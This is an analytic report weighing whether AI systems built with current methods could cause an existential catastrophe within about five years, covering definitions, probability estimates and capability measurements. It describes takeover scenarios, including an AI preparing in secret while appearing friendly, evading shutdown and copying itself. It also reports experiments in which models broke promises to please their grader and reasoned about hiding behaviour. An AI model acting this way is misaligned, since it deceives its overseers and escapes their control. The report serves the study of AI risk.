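# Could a near-future AI system built with current machine-learning methods cause an existential catastrophe?

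## The question and its terms

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's future or ruins it for good. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are the classic natural candidates, and nuclear weapons were the first human-made ones. Over the past few decades, a growing number of researchers have added artificial intelligence (AI) to the list. Most early researchers had in mind a machine far more intelligent than any person, which nobody then knew how to build. The narrower and more pressing question now is whether an AI system built in the next few years, by extending the methods companies already use, could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity.

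In this report, a *near-future system* is one that could plausibly exist within about five years, by around the end of 2031. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), one of the most careful statements of the worry, uses a horizon of 2070, so its claims can depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. Because the horizon here is much shorter, the evidence has to come mostly from systems that already exist and how fast they are changing.

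### How current systems are built

Engineers write the instructions for conventional software, but they train today's AI systems on examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains the process. Developers begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or "weight". They feed the network examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next answer is slightly better. No engineer writes the rules that the network ends up following, and nobody can simply read them from the trained network.

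The first stage, pre-training, exposes the network to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips; developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting system has broad knowledge but little polish. Post-training then shapes it for use. The important technique here is reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task and receives a reward signal, and the training process modifies it to do better next time. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini stress that the designer does not specify how to carry out the task. The reward may reflect the preferences of human raters or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. Developers have also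 trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came mostly from making models larger, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software, accounts or equipment. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and that runs it in a loop of planning, acting and checking the result. A system that answers one question and stops can do little except through the person who reads the answer. That route also matters, and *uplift* is the usual word for the increase in what a person or group can do because of AI help.

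A trained model is a file of numbers, which is easy to copy. Some developers keep the file on their own servers. Others publish it as an *open-weight model*, which anyone with the necessary hardware can run and nobody can recall. Ability also spreads through "distillation", in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have fine-tuned a highly capable model this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because models are easy to copy, a system might also be capable of *autonomous replication*, which means setting up and sustaining working copies of itself without human help.

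*Current methods* means large neural networks that are trained on data and then by reinforcement learning, run as agents with tools, and improved mainly by scale and refinement. A successor that AI systems help to design still counts if it is built in the same way. So does an agent with better long-term memory, or one that keeps learning while in use, since developers are already working on both. A machine based on a quite new principle does not count. The boundary is blurry, and it is hard for outsiders to judge because the public and policymakers know little about the systems that companies run only internally.

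### What counts as an existential catastrophe

People use "the end of the world" for anything from the fall of governments to the death of the last human being. The philosopher Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with civilisation intact "but locked into a terrible form". Extinction is easy to define, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, grants that it is a useful concept but finds that it leaves out cases that analysts fear at least as much, because they would be similarly bad.

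*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adapts the three endpoints to AI. In human extinction, no living human remains. In irreversible collapse, people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its ability to decide its own future and every realistic means of regaining it, even if people stay alive and numerous.

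This last endpoint is broader than Ord's dystopia, which has little or no value in it, because a disempowered humanity might be healthy and rich. Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe therefore depends partly on values, and Carlsmith makes it a separate premise rather than part of a definition. Carlsmith also does not assume that humans should always keep power. The worry is about AI systems disempowering people who have lost control of them. *Takeover* therefore means that AI systems seize decisive power against the will of the people they displace. Disempowerment can also happen without a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slow route in which institutions delegate one decision after another to machines, each time for sensible reasons, until the people formally in charge can no longer change anything.

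A *global catastrophe* is harm on a worldwide scale from which humanity could still recover. For example, a disaster that killed 90 per cent of the people now alive would be by far the worst event in recorded history, but it would leave about 800 million people, roughly the world's population in the middle of the eighteenth century. It would not be extinction, and it might not be an existential catastrophe either, since the survivors could well rebuild if they had farmland, tools and books.

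Such a disaster would become existential if the survivors also died or if the damage ruled out recovery. Whether the survivors would die is hard enough to establish that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, devoted a whole study to it. As an example of damage that rules out recovery, Ord described a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and also ruins the environment, in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books. With AI, the cause of the disaster might also remain active afterwards and oppose the survivors. Carlsmith contrasts a capable agent, which might resist attempts to remove it, with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist.

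Permanence is hard to show. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a society's failure to recover after a century does not prove that it never will. One would also need to explain why recovery stays out of reach.

*Loss of control* needs the same care, because policy documents often use it as if it named the catastrophe itself. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in Bengio's international report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose an agent copied itself onto rented servers around the world, and companies and police needed a ruinously expensive year to remove it. That would meet the definition, but humanity would still be in charge afterwards. The loss is permanent only if regaining control is impossible, and even then extinction need not follow.

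### From superintelligence to takeover-capable AI

The modern debate took its shape from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual domain; Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use nearly the same definition. Bostrom asked which abilities such a system would need in order to take over the world, and arrived at six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, sets them out with their uses:

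- intelligence amplification, to improve its own mind
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, to create military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, to pay for the rest

Bostrom called an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so a system with the hacking superpower would have to outclass all the world's hackers and defenders together. A system might use one ability to gain the others. If it had great skill in AI research, for example, it could build itself the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers create a "seed" AI that comes to drive most of its own improvement and undergoes an intelligence explosion. It then prepares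 in secret while appearing friendly, and finally acts openly, perhaps by killing the humans at the outset.

An AI that surpassed everyone else combined at strategy, hacking and weapons research could almost certainly defeat everyone else, so the dispute is over whether an AI would have these superpowers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, objected to its assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the relation between a supercomputer and a man to that between a man and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the relation between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but don't rule them. The argument also needs an intelligence explosion to happen first, so for the next five years it is no stronger than the forecast that one will occur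 in that time.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that AI systems no more able than people could prevail over humanity by sheer numbers. He had in mind *human-level systems*, which can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do. Bales and colleagues call this route "supernumerosity". They distinguish it from "supercapability", their preferred name for what Bostrom's argument needs, because the argument requires skill at tasks that bring power, not a single thing called general intelligence. They add that humans might simply hand power to AI systems, for example by giving them control of an army's drones.

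Carlsmith sets a weaker requirement in another way. The systems in his argument must outperform the best humans at *some* set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, and persuasion, but they may be mediocre at the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists abilities relevant to loss of control that are much like Bostrom's: persuasion, cyber attacks, earning or seizing money and computing power, and AI research. It adds evasion of oversight, and it does not require a system to exceed the rest of civilisation combined at each ability.

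For these reasons, some researchers define the dangerous threshold by results. *Takeover-capable AI* would have a realistic chance of taking decisive power in the world as it actually stands, whatever its other abilities. The exact line has been hard to draw. On one early definition, a system qualifies if it would give its holder, or itself, more than a one-in-four chance of takeover, assuming nobody else had powerful AI. Critics replied that this assumption largely determines which systems qualify. A leading AI company with a guaranteed monopoly on the technology could perhaps become dominant by building on its current systems, in which case takeover-capable AI would already exist and the term would be useless.

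A revised version puts the threshold at the point where plausible interventions in human institutions, over a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a takeover. An AI agent loose on one company's servers would not meet this threshold if outsiders could still defeat the attempt by forcing the company to improve its security. The revised definition is harder to apply if only one large country can build powerful AI, because it is unclear what plausible intervention would ultimately prevent a takeover. The definition's proposer answered that delay should count as success, which saves the definition but makes it somewhat less precise. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* suggests a similar threshold, real-world strategic ability that surpasses that of the most competitive humans. Its chief concern is AI built to serve as chief executives, generals and presidents. Its author concedes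 that this threshold still needs to be defined more precisely.

The vagueness is tolerable because capability for takeover really does depend on the surroundings as well as on the machine. The same agent might be takeover-capable in a world full of automated factories and robots, but not in one where power stations need human workers. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability of AI systems to keep their power, chips and machines running without human labour. If a system without it killed everyone, that system would soon stop working too. It would have caused extinction without being able to rule, so not every endpoint requires a takeover-capable system.

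### Could it, would it try, and how likely is it?

Much of the disagreement over AI risk comes from conflating three questions: whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe, whether it would try to, and how likely such a catastrophe is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates the first two by distinguishing capabilities that undermine human control from "propensities", meaning how often and why systems use those capabilities.

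Whether a system would try depends largely on *misalignment*, a difference between what the system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Bales and colleagues give two small examples. In the first, developers trained a system to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points endlessly. In the second, a system trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up protective shields, and kept doing so in places without monsters. The first problem came from the wrong reward, and the second from learned behaviour that carried over badly to new conditions. Both cases were harmless. They show that training can instil something the developers did not intend, but not that a more capable agent would seek power. A catastrophe also does not require misalignment, since a person could deliberately direct a system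 to cause one.

An estimate of likelihood combines all the relevant factors in one number. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises, each conditional on those before it, and reached about 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Two people may both say 5 per cent for different reasons. One may believe that AI systems could easily overpower humanity but will almost certainly behave well, while the other believes that they will often behave badly but could hardly ever succeed in overpowering humanity.

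The question is whether a near-future system could cause an existential catastrophe. Here "could" means that an attempt, by the system itself or by people directing it, would have a realistic chance of success against the defences that others would mount. Physical possibility alone is not enough. If the answer is no, the likelihood of such a catastrophe over the next five years is close to nil, whatever the systems pursue, but a yes leaves the likelihood open. The systems' motives can still affect the answer, because a plan that needs a million copies of a system to act together works only if the copies are pursuing the same thing.

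## The steps an argument must establish

A near-future system could be very capable, and could sometimes misbehave, without being able to cause an existential catastrophe. Several further things would have to be true as well, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next. Most versions of the argument need these six steps:

1. The system, alone or as many copies, is capable enough to carry out a catastrophic plan.
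2. Something sets it on a catastrophic course, such as its own goals or a person's orders.
3. It gets resources that people cannot simply take back, such as money, computing power, equipment or human helpers.
4. It avoids detection and shutdown for long enough to use them.
5. It does decisive harm or seizes decisive power.
6. The outcome lasts, because nobody survives or because the survivors cannot regain what they lost.

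The steps need not happen in this order. A system that runs an army's drones already has resources before anything goes wrong, and a system that everyone trusts may not need to hide. In gradual disempowerment, nobody has to seize anything. Anyone who argues that the danger is real must still explain how the process could continue despite the people who would want to stop it.

Ruling out a single route to catastrophe is easier than establishing it, because a sceptic only has to show that one step is impossible. But to show that no near-future system could cause a catastrophe, the sceptic has to rule out every route.

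### Other ways of dividing the argument

The six premises of Carlsmith divide the argument differently. Each credence is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
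| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact (say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
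| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives his original estimate of 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10. Even at the time, he would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises exactly. He warns against relying on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent.

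Three of the premises, those on incentives, alignment and harmful deployment, concern whether people will release systems that seek power. They expand the second step of the chain above. A single premise, that power-seeking grows into disempowerment, covers getting resources, evading shutdown and defeating human resistance. Carlsmith gives this premise a probability of 40 per cent and notes that it requires a large escalation, since a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control. He thinks people might well respond to such damage with recalls, new laws and international agreements.

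The 5 per cent is therefore a poor guide to whether such systems could win. The 40 per cent is more relevant, but it is conditional on power-seeking systems having already done enormous damage. It also covers the period to 2070, by which time the systems could be far stronger than anything plausible by 2031.

The RAND researchers who studied human extinction worked from the other end. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, lists in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* four things that the AI would need:

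- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical factories or the means of launching weapons
- the ability to persuade humans to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it, since killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse

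Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. That conclusion depends on the order of events. In the team's scenarios, the AI has to kill everyone while governments and companies are still functioning and can resist. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that the AI might take control first. It could then order one part of the population to kill another, without needing to act quickly.

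If an AI takes control before causing extinction, it needs secrecy only until the takeover and needs no plan for extinction beforehand. It could also keep using human labour for as long as it needed to. This is a fair objection to treating the four requirements as universal, but it assumes that the AI has already taken over, which is the hardest step to establish for a near-future system. The requirements also apply only to extinction. A system that permanently ruled over living people would need neither the objective of killing them nor the ability to operate without them.

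Sienicki and Sienicki instead list the barriers that would have to fail: technical alignment, evaluation before release, containment, governance, intervention once something has gone wrong, and the survival or recovery of enough people and institutions. One effective barrier can prevent the catastrophe if it acts on the right mechanism in time. A route to catastrophe may also bypass a barrier. For example, alignment does not make anyone safer if the system obeys a malicious user, and an accurate evaluation does not help if the company releases the system anyway.

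They add a piece of bookkeeping that guards against a common slip. Let C be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, let E be any existential outcome, and let Q be the chance that humanity avoids every such outcome if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose, for illustration, that a civilisation-scale disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and that humanity would then have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding permanent ruin. The first term is 0.5 per cent. Treating every such disaster as existential would give 10 per cent, twenty times as much. The second term covers gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a disaster. Analysts who consider only sudden attacks leave it out.

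Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct what they call the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", a popular objection based on there being many barriers to catastrophe. The argument is more reassuring if the barriers would fail separately. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards that look separate may rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information, and so may fail together.

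### Multiplying the steps

If we grant the motive, the argument must still establish five steps, and its conclusion can be unlikely even if each step seems plausible. For example, if each step has a 50 per cent chance of holding and the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

But the steps are probably not independent. Whatever makes a system good at getting money may also make it good at hiding and planning. Suppose there is an even chance that near-future systems will be excellent strategists, and that each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding if they are and a 20 per cent chance if they are not. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance overall, as before. But the chance that all five hold is now half of 0.8⁵ plus half of 0.2⁵, which is about 16 per cent, or about five times the earlier answer.

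Each later step should be given its probability *assuming the earlier ones have happened*, and people are bad at imagining this. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each about 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives Trump a chance of under 2 per cent, but he won the nomination.

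*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post about the complaint, quotes Yudkowsky's view that Silver was probably applying his existing picture of Trump to the later stages, when he should have asked what the world would be like if Trump had already passed the earlier ones. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a second problem. People who have learned to fear overconfidence hesitate to give any stage 90 per cent, so adding stages can push the overall probability as low as one likes. Late in the race, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 per cent chance of the nomination. That implied something like 80 per cent for winning enough delegates and 90 per cent for then getting through the convention, and either figure would have sounded rash on its own.

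Carlsmith knew of this problem and restated his argument with only three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product is again about 5 per cent, but he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the two versions, so the match does less to confirm the estimate than it appears to. He also observes that merging premises can hide how many conditions must hold. Some conclusions do depend on many conditions, and multiplying the probabilities is then correct.

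Alternative routes to catastrophe also raise the total probability. If there were three independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance, the total would be about 9 per cent. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound partly because power-seeking systems could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. He also leaves out catastrophes caused by people who use AI to gain power for themselves.

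But counting routes can mislead as badly as counting steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite mistake, in which someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes and then adds the estimates up. Adding ten routes at 10 per cent each gives 100 per cent, but if the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent. If all ten needed the same capability, the total could not exceed the chance that the system had it. Many proposed AI catastrophes share steps in this way. A biological attack and a seizure of weapons might both require a system that can work undetected for months, in which case one good method of detection would make both less likely.

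An overlooked step has the reverse effect. If the plan also depends on something nobody listed, such as a steady supply of spare parts, and this has an independent 50 per cent chance, the 3 per cent falls to 1.6 per cent and the 16 per cent falls to 8 per cent. Such omissions are easy to make because a story about the future sounds complete even with many steps missing.

These calculations cannot produce a trustworthy probability, because nobody has measured the inputs. They are more useful for deciding which steps to investigate. If five independent steps each have a 50 per cent chance, proving that one is certain only raises the total from about 3 per cent to about 6 per cent, while proving that one is impossible reduces it to zero for that route. Evidence of a firm obstacle is therefore more useful than further evidence that some step is easy, as long as the obstacle lies on every route.

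### What could set a system on a catastrophic course

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Bales and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computing power, and it would prove more theorems if nobody switched it off. It could therefore have reason to seek money and avoid being switched off even if it had no hostility toward people.

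Scholars have questioned parts of this. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a system might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argues more generally that what matters is whether power would help with the goals future systems end up having, which training and human intentions will constrain, and not whether it would help with most imaginable goals.

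Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows an AI system will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. The argument for catastrophe also needs a stronger claim, which requires further support: that the system will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control.

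Showing that a system is misaligned does not show that it is dangerous, because misalignment comes in degrees. In Thorstad's example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered humanity, or care so much about something else that it was willing to disempower humanity to get it.

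Thorstad doubts that training will produce anything so extreme, because today's language models understand morality well. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of a machine that follows its instructions too literally. But it shows only that the model could give the right answer when asked, not what a model will do when its training has rewarded something else.

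An experiment at Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to testing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers want or to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two normally look identical because the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

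The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time when they implied that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On average across 14 other coding evaluations, the model also sided more with the grader as training progressed, while its response to other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

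This is good evidence that current methods can instil an aim the developers did not intend. It also weakens Thorstad's reassurance from GPT-4o's answer, since a model that aims to please its grader will give good answers to moral questions whenever it expects the grader to reward them. But seeking high marks is very different from seeking power, and the versions in the experiment had no safety training and were given only small tasks. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model might behave unpredictably when ungraded, or even try to seize control of the grading, but they tested neither possibility.

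Their measure also cannot distinguish between two kinds of model that would pose very different risks. The first has approval as its final goal, and might pursue nothing further once it had corrupted its own scores. The second seeks approval to protect some other goal until it can pursue that goal safely. Only the second has an obvious reason to wait for a chance to take over, although the first might come into conflict with people who tried to correct its scores.

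Evidence on power-seeking itself is mixed. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open-weight model, saved at successive stages of training. The tasks test whether the model reasons about actions such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour, and another AI model judged the answers. Such reasoning appeared in 25 per cent of answers before the model was trained on comparisons between answers. The rate rose to 46 per cent early in the reinforcement learning that followed, then fell to 12 per cent by the end.

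If reinforcement learning steadily pushed models towards power, the rate should have kept rising. Instead it fell from 25 to 12 per cent, which is evidence against a simple version of the worry. But the fall amounts to ten tasks, and when a second AI judge scored the same answers, it agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of them at the peak, though on 88 per cent at the end. The study also measured a small model's written answers rather than a capable agent's actions.

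The two experiments are compatible because a model could become more sensitive to its grader and also write less about seizing power, particularly if it had learned that graders dislike such talk. Nobody has shown that this explains the fall in OLMo-3's scores, but the possibility means that a drop in alarming answers doesn't prove the model's underlying aims have improved.

None of these mechanisms is necessary if a person directs an AI system to cause a catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* covers only existential risks that arise from human decisions, and identifies biological weapons and cyberattacks as the greatest near-term concerns. Swoboda and colleagues also distinguish misuse from systems that pursue their own goals, and note that AI could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. Bales and colleagues mention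 that people might deliberately give a system power-seeking goals, which would make the dispute over instrumental convergence irrelevant.

Human direction changes the other steps as well. A person can open bank accounts, rent buildings and vouch for the system to others, and a government could supply laboratories and soldiers. But very few people want everyone dead, and those who do rarely run a government. More people want to rule the world, and one of them might order a system to gather power and then lose control of it, which could start a catastrophe that person never intended.

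This is enough to establish the second step as feasible. Neither Thorstad's argument nor the fall in OLMo-3's scores rules out a system having a dangerous aim, and someone could maliciously order a system to pursue one even if its training had no flaw. How often systems would pursue such aims is unknown, but that affects the likelihood of a catastrophe rather than its feasibility.

### How much detail the argument owes

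People who find the danger implausible often ask how an AI would cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a reasonable version of this demand: each step in the argument needs its own empirical or theoretical support, and evidence for one step does not establish the others. They hold their own side to the same standard. They agree that a system could create serious risks without being superintelligent, through specialised abilities or very wide use, but they say this does not show that moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe.

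A common reply, popularized by Yudkowsky, compares the situation to chess. An amateur playing a world champion can be confident of losing without being able to predict any of the champion's moves. Anyone who could predict them all would be as good as the champion. On this view, it is unreasonable to demand the AI's exact plan, and showing that a particular scenario would fail proves little, because a cleverer opponent would choose a different one.

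The inference is sound in chess for two reasons. First, players have long records against one another, from which the rating system calculates an expected result. A player with a rating advantage of *d* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 400-point advantage means about 91 per cent of the available points. Second, both sides have the same pieces and the same number of moves. A champion who began without a queen or either rook would probably lose to a competent club player, despite being much better at chess.

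An AI system trying to take over would start with few resources. People own the computers it runs on, control the electricity and command the armies, and they could respond to an attempt by changing the conditions it operates under. An advocate who assumes a superintelligence can answer that it would anticipate and counter any attempt to control it, as in the standard reasoning that Swoboda and colleagues set out. That reasoning assumes the system's superiority instead of explaining how it would overcome people's advantages.

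Someone arguing about a human-level system cannot use this reply. By definition, the system has no large general advantage over skilled people, so it has no equivalent of the 400 rating points. The argument must rest on numbers, speed, coordination or surprise, which are more like the strengths of an army than of a chess player. Whether a large army wins depends on whether it can feed itself and where it has to fight. Anyone who predicts that a million copies of a human-level system would defeat humanity must therefore explain what the copies would run on and why nobody would turn them off.

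The reply still works within a single step. If a system had repeatedly broken into well-defended computer networks, one could expect it to break into another without naming the flaw it would use. Its record of intrusions would serve the same purpose as the chess rating. But a measured advantage can stand in for detail only in the field where researchers measured it, so this record would provide little evidence about whether the system could keep a power station running afterwards.

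People should also limit the detail they publish, because a convincing recipe for killing everyone would be dangerous in itself. A mechanism can still be specific enough to assess. For example, one can ask whether a plan needs a factory, whether the system could get access to one, and who would notice, without describing what the factory would make. Sceptics who say that somebody would stop the system should likewise be able to say who would do it and how they would know in time.

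Building a simplified model of the world and seeing what happens in it may not settle such disputes, for reasons Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) explain in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They ask what a model would have to contain for us to learn anything from it about the usual argument for this hypothesis, but they do not say whether the hypothesis is true.

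They illustrate the method with a rocket. Suppose Bob predicts that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help test this prediction, but a model with a stationary Moon cannot, because it leaves out the motion on which Bob's prediction depends.

The argument for extinction relies on much more. Its advocates say that people cannot fully specify what they value, so a useful model cannot simply give the AI two buttons marked "help" and "harm". They also say that an AI could take apart nearly anything for resources, so nearly everything in the model must be open to change. The model must include an outcome that represents human extinction and at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents the AI could influence, the ability to copy itself, safeguards it could attack because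 they are part of the world, or possibilities the designers did not foresee. The model must also be at least an attempt to represent reality.

Each of these requirements makes the model harder to solve. Experts can find the best strategy in a simple game and prove it is the best, but simple games leave out most of what the argument is about. Nobody can work out the best strategy in the real world, which does contain everything the argument needs. The remaining option is to experiment with powerful AI, which might cause the disaster under study. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

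This makes a proof in either direction seriously difficult, and it explains why a safe result in a toy environment should reassure nobody. The difficulty applies less strongly to near-future systems, because Kovarik and colleagues assume an AI capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, and no system of the next five years is likely to be that capable. They also allow that researchers might learn something by breaking the question into smaller parts. Researchers can test whether an agent finds a hidden flaw in a network or notices that someone is watching it, and engineers can estimate how long a data centre would run without maintenance. None of this requires a model of the whole world, but it leaves open how the parts would interact, which can matter a great deal, as the calculations above show.

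## How capable a system built with current methods could be

A catastrophic plan would probably take an AI system weeks or months of independent work, with nobody to define the tasks or check the results. Exam scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a system could carry one out. Several research groups now gather better evidence by giving agents whole jobs and checking the finished product.

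### How well agents work alone

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing for a human-level system. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent matched or beat the freelancer on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's newest model did so on 41.3 per cent when working at high effort.

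That is a large gain for a single year, but the model still failed on nearly 60% of the projects. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most work because the client has already decided what to ask for.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather the background and use tools, and Epoch grades the result by the standards it expects of human work. In October the leading models earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models the following month. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two reached a contractor's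 level at analysing a data centre. A model can score well and still miss the employee standard because a report that is mostly right can contain an error that makes it unusable.

The best-known measure of long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors first attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, which a program can grade automatically. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. In a simplified form,

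p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The value *h* is the agent's "50 per cent time horizon". It measures difficulty, and says nothing about how long the agent can run unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

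In early 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few tasks left that were hard enough for the best models, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take. Since May, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours on this set of tasks is unreliable.

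Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But a doubling does not always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

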